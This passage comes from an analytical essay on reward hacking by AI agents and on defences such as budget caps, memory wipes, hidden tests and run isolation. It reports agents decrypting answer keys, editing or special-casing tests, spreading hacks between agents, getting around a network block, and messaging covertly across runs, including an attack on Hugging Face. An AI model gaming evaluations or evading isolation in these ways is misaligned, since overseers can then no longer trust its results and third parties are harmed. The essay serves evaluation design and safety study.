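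The evidence for this is thin. Each model attempted five chains of each length, for a total of 65 chains per length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five represents about five chains. Some of the benchmark's smallest rates are also hard to reconcile with its sample sizes. One model's reported rate on a family of tasks is 0.3%, but a single exploit across ten instances of six steps each would be a rate of 1.7%.

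### Memory between episodes

Roth and colleagues also had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. They ran three models 20 times each. A file somewhere in the agent's folders held the secret word. The agents often played several games before first opening the file, and an agent that had opened it once nearly always opened it again. Two other models never opened it.

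Memory may not explain all of that repetition. Some runs may have been more prone to hacking from the start, and Roth and colleagues did not check this by running the same ten games with the memory wiped. But memory clearly played a part in at least one run, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the file it had decrypted in the previous game and considered whether the same approach would work again.

An episode limit and a memory wipe guard against different things. Suppose the file is in one of twenty folders and the agent opens two folders per game.

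| | Chance of finding the file within two games | Chance within ten games | Average number of games exploited, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent remembers earlier games | 20% | 100% | 5.5 |
| Designer wipes memory after each game | 19% | 65% | 1 |

Wiping the memory prevents most repeated use of the exploit, but the agent still finds the file at least once in most sets of ten games. Stopping after two games does much more to prevent the first find. The number of games therefore matters more than the memory if a single use would be a disaster, but wiping the memory is well worth doing if the harm builds up with each use.

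Wiping the memory protects far more when a score gives partial credit, as in the thirty-choice example.

Roth and colleagues also varied how well they hid the file. At the easiest level, the prompt gave its location, and at the hardest, the agent had to find the file among many decoys and decrypt it. Exploitation fell steadily as the file became harder to find. For Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, it was 100% when the prompt gave the location and zero at every other level. Thirty runs without exploitation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so the zeros don't show that knowledge restriction was completely successful. On a wider set of eleven games, with the file one folder deep, the same two models opened it in 12% and 1.8% of runs.

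Wiping an agent's own memory also doesn't remove what other agents have left behind. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they hacked a test suite, then gave other agents some of their passing solutions, from different tasks, as reference material. One of the small models usually added a configuration file that made failing tests show as passing. The table gives the share of submissions in which the other agents hacked after seeing that model's solutions.

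| Agent | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Most of the open models tested had exploit rates near zero, some perhaps because they could not recognise or reproduce the exploit. The agents that did pick it up needed hardly any search, because another model had already found it during training. On hard tasks, the exploit sometimes kept spreading after its original source had left, as each agent learned from the previous one's code. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally made it less common.

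A designer who relies on fresh starts therefore has to clear shared notes, code and files as well as each agent's own memory. This is often impractical, because passing code along is the point of having several agents work on one project. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of hacks that got through, but a separate reviewing agent also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Hidden, read-only and editable tests

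Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) directly tested restricting access in *ImpossibleBench*. They took real software bugs from a standard benchmark and changed the tests to contradict the task description. They told agents to follow the description and to stop if the tests were flawed, so any agent that passed had cheated. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the tasks when the tests contradicted each other, and 76% when a single expected value was wrong.

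In those runs, the agents could read and edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues compared this with two restrictions:

- Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks.
- Making the tests read-only restored honest performance. It worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but agents could still write code that recognised a test and returned the answer it wanted.

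The near-zero rate follows partly from the experiment's design, because an agent can hardly special-case a wrong answer it has never seen, just as the booking service can't build a lookup table without the forty references. But a few exploits would work without seeing the tests. Some agents with access to the tests returned an object that counted as equal to anything, which can pass even an unread test. Agents without access seldom passed that way, and most of their few passes seem to have come from code written to cope with unexpected tests. Hiding the tests may therefore have given agents less reason to look for an exploit, as well as less information for building one, because they never saw a test fail.

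Zhong and colleagues also allowed agents up to ten submissions, with feedback on failed tests. This raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the honest pass rate from 80% to 83%. The attempts were far from independent, since ten independent attempts, each with a 33% chance of cheating, would include at least one cheat 98% of the time. Agents that cheated on a task usually did so by their first submission. They could also read the tests and run code before submitting anything, so much of their search did not count toward the cap on submissions.

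Letting agents give up had a larger effect. When they could end a run by asking for human help, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly found that an option to give up strongly reduced exploitation by OpenAI's and xAI's models but not by the others. An agent that must keep submitting until it passes will use its whole budget on an impossible task, which it can pass only by finding an exploit.

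Unlike in the games and the multi-step tasks, agents in *ImpossibleBench* cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. The altered tasks had no honest solution, so difficulty could not make one harder to find. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs longer to understand the code in a difficult task, even just to cheat. As in the training experiments, cheating seems to depend on how the exploit compares with honest work.

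### Hardening the environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested four defences separately and together. Combined, they cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while honest success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

| Defence | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names and intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% |
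| Grader outside the agent's workspace, with strict checks on its input | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Only some of these measures count as knowledge restriction. Restricting file access comes closest, and on its own it removed a little over a third of the exploits. Strict input checks and step verification change what the evaluator will accept, so they remove exploits instead of making them slower to find. Even the file restriction does more than conceal the grader's data. It removes the data from the agent's environment, so no amount of searching there will find it. Honest work hardly suffered, probably because the agents had no legitimate use for that data. The tests in *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, helped honest agents find their own mistakes.

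### Using a success curve to choose a cap

To base a budget cap on evidence, a designer would need to know how the chance of an exploit grows with the budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how agents' success at cybersecurity tasks changes with budget. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with the company Irregular, that gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The results do not measure metric exploits, because breaking into a system was the assigned task.

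Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents failed with 10 million tokens but succeeded with 50 million. A designer who tested agents only at 10 million tokens and concluded that they couldn't do those tasks would have been wrong.

If exploits followed the same pattern, lowering a cap would prevent fewer of them than the sampling formula implies. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On a logarithmic curve through those points, cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 5 million lowers the success rate to about 12%. With a constant hit rate per token, the same cut would lower it to 3.5%. The logarithmic curve probably falls more slowly because tasks differ in difficulty and the easy ones need few tokens.

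The curve is also least informative at low levels of risk, which matter most for safety. The line in AISI's example, if extended to smaller budgets, reaches zero at about a million tokens and then turns negative, so a designer can't use it to choose a cap that would keep the risk below one in 1,000. Choosing that cap would require many runs at small budgets.

Irregular also proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For exploits, this would be the cost of searching for one. As the budget per attempt grows, the cost per success falls at first, because very short runs almost never succeed. It rises again once longer runs mostly prolong failures. Capping each attempt well below the budget where the cost per success is lowest would make every exploit more expensive to find, even for someone who could make unlimited attempts.

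AISI warns that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity, and cites results suggesting that it fails for some software engineering tasks. Exploitation may follow the pattern even less closely, because an agent can find an exploit and choose not to use it. None of the studies above measured exploitation at more than a few levels of reasoning effort, too few to draw a curve.

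## Recorded cases from long runs and large numbers of runs

Developers have published accounts of exploits that nobody planted, which models found during ordinary training or evaluation. Some of these searches used tens of millions of tokens or more than a thousand agents, budgets that few controlled tests reach.

Trial and error can find such exploits without any understanding of the evaluator, as it did in two of the 26 cases that Dharna, Lu and colleagues collected in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). In one, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, walls and ramps, and earned reward only for hiding or finding. The first version of the space had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added a boundary and a penalty for leaving. The seekers later learned to climb from a ramp onto a box and ride it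 to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when off the ground.

The seekers had already learned to use ramps to get over walls, which was the kind of play the researchers wanted. Learning this made the exploit easier to find before the exploit itself had earned any reward.

In the other case, researchers trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make every monster look like a random one. Often a monster beside the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the success check counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. The researchers suspect that theirs did because a language model's estimates of progress guided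 its exploration toward rarer parts of the game.

Dharna and colleagues don't report how many episodes either search needed, so the cases can't show whether a smaller budget would have prevented the exploits.

### A benchmark that the model identified for itself

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that test how well a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it without telling the model which test it was taking. On two of the questions, the model worked out which benchmark it faced and decrypted the answers.

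The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes a case in which the model first searched honestly through about 30 million tokens, on dozens of sites and in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it reasoned that the question was so oddly specific that it might come from a benchmark, and might even have no answer, to test whether an AI would admit defeat. The model went through the benchmarks it knew of, ruled out one after checking 122 of its questions, and arrived at BrowseComp.

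BrowseComp's makers encrypted the answers, but the method and the password were in public code. The model's web tool couldn't open the encrypted file, so the model found another copy, wrote a decryption program and recovered the answers to all 1,266 questions.

Withholding the benchmark's name gave very little protection. If the model could list a hundred benchmarks, it needed less than seven bits of information to identify the right one, and the style of the question gave clues about where to start. The encryption presumably helps keep the answers out of training data and ordinary search results, but it is weak against a model that is looking for them, because the key is public.

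On 16 other questions, the model tried the same approach and failed, mostly for practical reasons, such as its tool being unable to read the file or a site requiring a login. With a better web tool, it might have succeeded on some of these without any extra search.

Anthropic does not class this as an alignment failure, because it had not restricted how the model searched. Looking up the answer key would still count as cheating under NIST's definition, since the makers of a web-search test don't intend models to do that.

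The Decoder also reports that the model reached unintended solutions on 0.87% of questions when several agents worked together and on 0.24% when one agent worked alone. These rates correspond to the counts of 11 and three in Anthropic's corrections to the model's system card, the document that reports its test results. Since the model decrypted the answers on only two questions, in most of the 11 cases an agent probably came across an answer that had leaked onto the web.

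Several agents can open more pages than one, so they have more chances to find a leak. But the counts are small, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to three would occur about 6% of the time if the two arrangements were equally prone to unintended solutions. An earlier check had missed the three single-agent cases, so the full single-agent count may be higher.

### What a token cap would have cost

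A cap of 10 million tokens would have stopped the run described above long before the model changed its approach. The Decoder gives no token count for the other successful run, in which the model may have changed its approach much earlier.

The honest work lost to such a cap is harder to estimate. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents failed about 8% of the tasks when given 10 million tokens but solved those same tasks when given 50 million. If BrowseComp were similar, the cap would prevent about 100 honest answers and at most two decryptions. Web questions probably need fewer tokens than cybersecurity tasks, so the true number of lost answers may be much lower, but even a tenth of that estimate would be ten honest answers.

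On the question that took 30 million tokens, stopping would have lost little, because hundreds of searches had already failed. Opus 4.6 had considered that the question might be unanswerable but kept searching. A designer has to choose the cap before knowing which questions will go badly, so it may be better to let the model stop and report failure. This option greatly reduced cheating by some models in *ImpossibleBench*.

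Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 multi-agent questions again. The model still answered eight of them correctly, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Blocking the leaks removed those exploits with little effect on honest work, though Anthropic first had to know where the leaks were. A cap on search would have left them in place for any agent that came across one early.

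### Blocking one source of answers

Blocking a known source of solutions can lead an agent to look for another. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a case in which the Qwen team at Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train a coding agent on bugs from real software projects hosted on GitHub. A project's history can contain the later change that fixed the bug, so an agent can look up the solution. The team took the standard precautions, including removing the local copy's links to the online project.

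Later in training, the agents found other routes to the answers. Some tried to reconnect the local copy to GitHub, and others tried to download the project's history directly. Agents need the internet for documentation and software packages, so instead of cutting it off, the team blocked any command that combined the address of a code repository with a keyword for network access, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. The team then inspected transcripts by hand and concluded that it had effectively eliminated the reward hacking.

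The first precaution only delayed the exploit, since the agents bypassed it as they became more capable. The second seems to have worked, but the report doesn't give how many transcripts the team read. Even 300 clean transcripts would be consistent with a hit rate of up to 1%. The rule also depends on the wording of a command, so it might miss a copy of the solution on another site, such as the second copy of the BrowseComp file.

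In training runs by Hu and colleagues, stated prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking in four open models but did not prevent it. One of the models could still identify the exploits as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

The Qwen team also found that honest work needed more turns as training went on. With the blocking rule in place, the average run grew from 50 turns to 130. A cap of 100 turns would have looked generous at the start but would later have cut off many honest runs.

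Some exploits don't need a long search. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for MIRI, cites an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Capping attempts could not make an exploit that common unlikely without also preventing honest work.

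Rogero also describes a task on which GPT-5.6 Sol put code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. The query bounds for black-box search assume that a submission returns only a score, so they would not apply to an evaluator that can leak its tests in this way.

### Agents that shared what they found

The model that decrypted BrowseComp's answer file had the answers to every question, but the other runs could not use them. If the runs had been able to share files, one search of 30 million tokens would have supplied all 1,266 answers, at about 24,000 tokens each. A few months later, agents at OpenAI found a way to share files between runs.

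In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into software through a specified weakness and return a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

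Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in, so they could score only by using an exploit. OpenAI and the benchmark's developers had not intended this.

Working together, the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task, according to a summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its proof. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

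As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have submitted their fabricated proofs on the first day and scored points for them.

This is good evidence that ignorance of an evaluator can delay an exploit. The agents had a working method but failed to benefit from it for days because they were wrong about the scorer. But the same ignorance gave them a reason to attack other systems that might hold the missing information, and the attack on Hugging Face did far more harm than false benchmark scores would have. A designer who hides how the evaluator works has to consider what a system might do to find out.

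It is less clear how much the cooperation helped. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached some milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have. But they also saw conflicts and duplicated work, and the agents never found a general way around the check they imagined. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

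### Why a cap on each run understates the budget

Suppose each run has a one in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit. Across 1,200 isolated runs, the chance that at least one finds it is about 11%, and on average 0.12 runs use it. If the agents share what they find, the chance of a discovery is still about 11%, but every agent can then use the exploit, so the average number of runs that use it rises to as many as 136.

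Sharing matters even more when an exploit has several parts. Suppose an exploit depends on three separate facts about the scorer, and each run has a 1% chance of learning each fact.

| | Chance that some agent has all three facts |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.0001% |
| 1,200 isolated runs | 0.12% |
| 1,200 runs that share their findings | more than 99.99% |

A designer who tested isolated agents would measure a hit rate of one in a million and multiply it by 1,200. The result would be too low by a factor of more than 800 for the group that shares. The bound Np therefore can't be used for that group when p, the hit rate, is measured on isolated runs.

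The agents at OpenAI found several ways to get more out of capped runs. Some persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own runs but give the others information. A group can still use the end of a run that is worth little to an isolated agent about to fail. Agents also arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after their own runs had ended.

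The relevant search budget is the total across all runs that can exchange information, including later runs that can read what earlier runs left behind. A cap on each run limits that total only if the number of runs is also capped or the runs are isolated from one another.

Persistent search can also defeat isolation. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had been passing messages through the same internal system for over two months during training, and that OpenAI didn't notice until the system crashed in early July. OpenAI patched the weaknesses it found and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through that system. A designer who relies on isolated runs would have to estimate the chance of a breach as well as the chance of an exploit.

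### How long a margin lasts as computing power grows

Search budgets also grow because developers buy more chips and chips get faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many requests from AI agents all the chips sold so far could serve at once. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' total computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimated in May that capacity for running models in general was more than tripling each year.

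Suppose a designer today sets a budget a thousand times smaller than the average search needed to find an exploit. The chance of finding it is then about 0.1%. If the budget grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches the average search cost after

log 1,000 / log g

years. At 4.6-fold growth, that takes about 4.5 years, and the chance of finding the exploit is then 63%. A designer who accepts a risk of 1% has much less time, because the budget needs to grow only tenfold, which takes about 18 months.

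A company's budgets can grow much faster than the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. At that rate, a thousandfold margin would be gone in about ten months.

| Growth in the search budget | Time until a thousandfold margin is gone |
|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year | 7.2 years |
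| 3-fold a year | 6.3 years |
| 4.6-fold a year | 4.5 years |
| Doubling every month | 10 months |

Nobody can keep doubling a budget every month for long, since that would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year. Epoch AI also expects the 4.6-fold rate to fall. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language report on the estimate, gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the past year's growth. It also reports that chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 provided 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If budgets grew 3.3-fold a year, the margin would last 5.8 years.

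These calculations assume that a developer spends its extra capacity on longer searches, or more of them, for the same kind of task. If the developer keeps the total search budget fixed, growth in computing power doesn't change the chance of finding the exploit. This is an advantage over cryptography, where the designer can't control how much computing power an attacker buys.

However, the designer has to cap the right quantity to limit search. In Epoch AI's model, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can serve eight times as many agent requests as the older H200, so a cap on chip-hours allows far more search on the newer chip. A cap in dollars also allows more search when tokens get cheaper. Faster chips don't affect a cap of a million tokens per run, but total search still grows if the developer starts more runs.

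The hit rate can change even when the total number of tokens is fixed, because a new model may need fewer tokens to find the same exploit. The estimated computation needed to break HAWK fell by a factor of trillions after one new idea. Nobody has a growth rate for such improvements, so they can't go in the table.

### Exploits that leave no record

Published cases are a biased sample of searches, because a search that finds no exploit usually leaves nothing to report, and the designer may never know that one existed. Each of the 26 cases in *AI Finds A Way* is interesting partly because something surprising happened. Together they show that searches do find unexpected exploits, but not how often.

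The bias also affects estimates of how long exploits take to find. Suppose 2,000 evaluators have one exploit each. Half of the exploits take an average of a million tokens to find, the other half take an average of a billion, and every search stops at 10 million tokens. If the chance of finding a given exploit is the same for each token, the searches find nearly all of the 1,000 easier exploits and about ten of the harder ones. The recorded discovery times would average about a million tokens, although the true average is about 500 million. The record would also leave out the roughly 990 evaluators for which the cap stopped the search before it found the exploit.

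BrowseComp is more informative than most cases because the number of questions is known and Anthropic reported the failed attempts. The length of every run, including those in which nothing went wrong, would allow better estimates of how long exploits take to find, but the published accounts of these cases don't include it. A clean run of 5 million tokens shows that finding an exploit in that run would have taken more than 5 million tokens, and standard methods for estimating survival times can use such incomplete observations.

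An opposite bias makes exploits seem rarer than they are, because some succeed without anyone noticing. For example, Anthropic's first check missed three of Opus 4.6's unintended solutions. The published cases don't provide a good way to tell which bias is larger.

A record without exploits may also reflect a weak search. Before the agent ate the mold, researchers could have counted every earlier algorithm's attempts at the Oracle task as trials without an exploit. The exploit was available throughout, so an exploit rate estimated from those trials would have been far too low for the stronger search.
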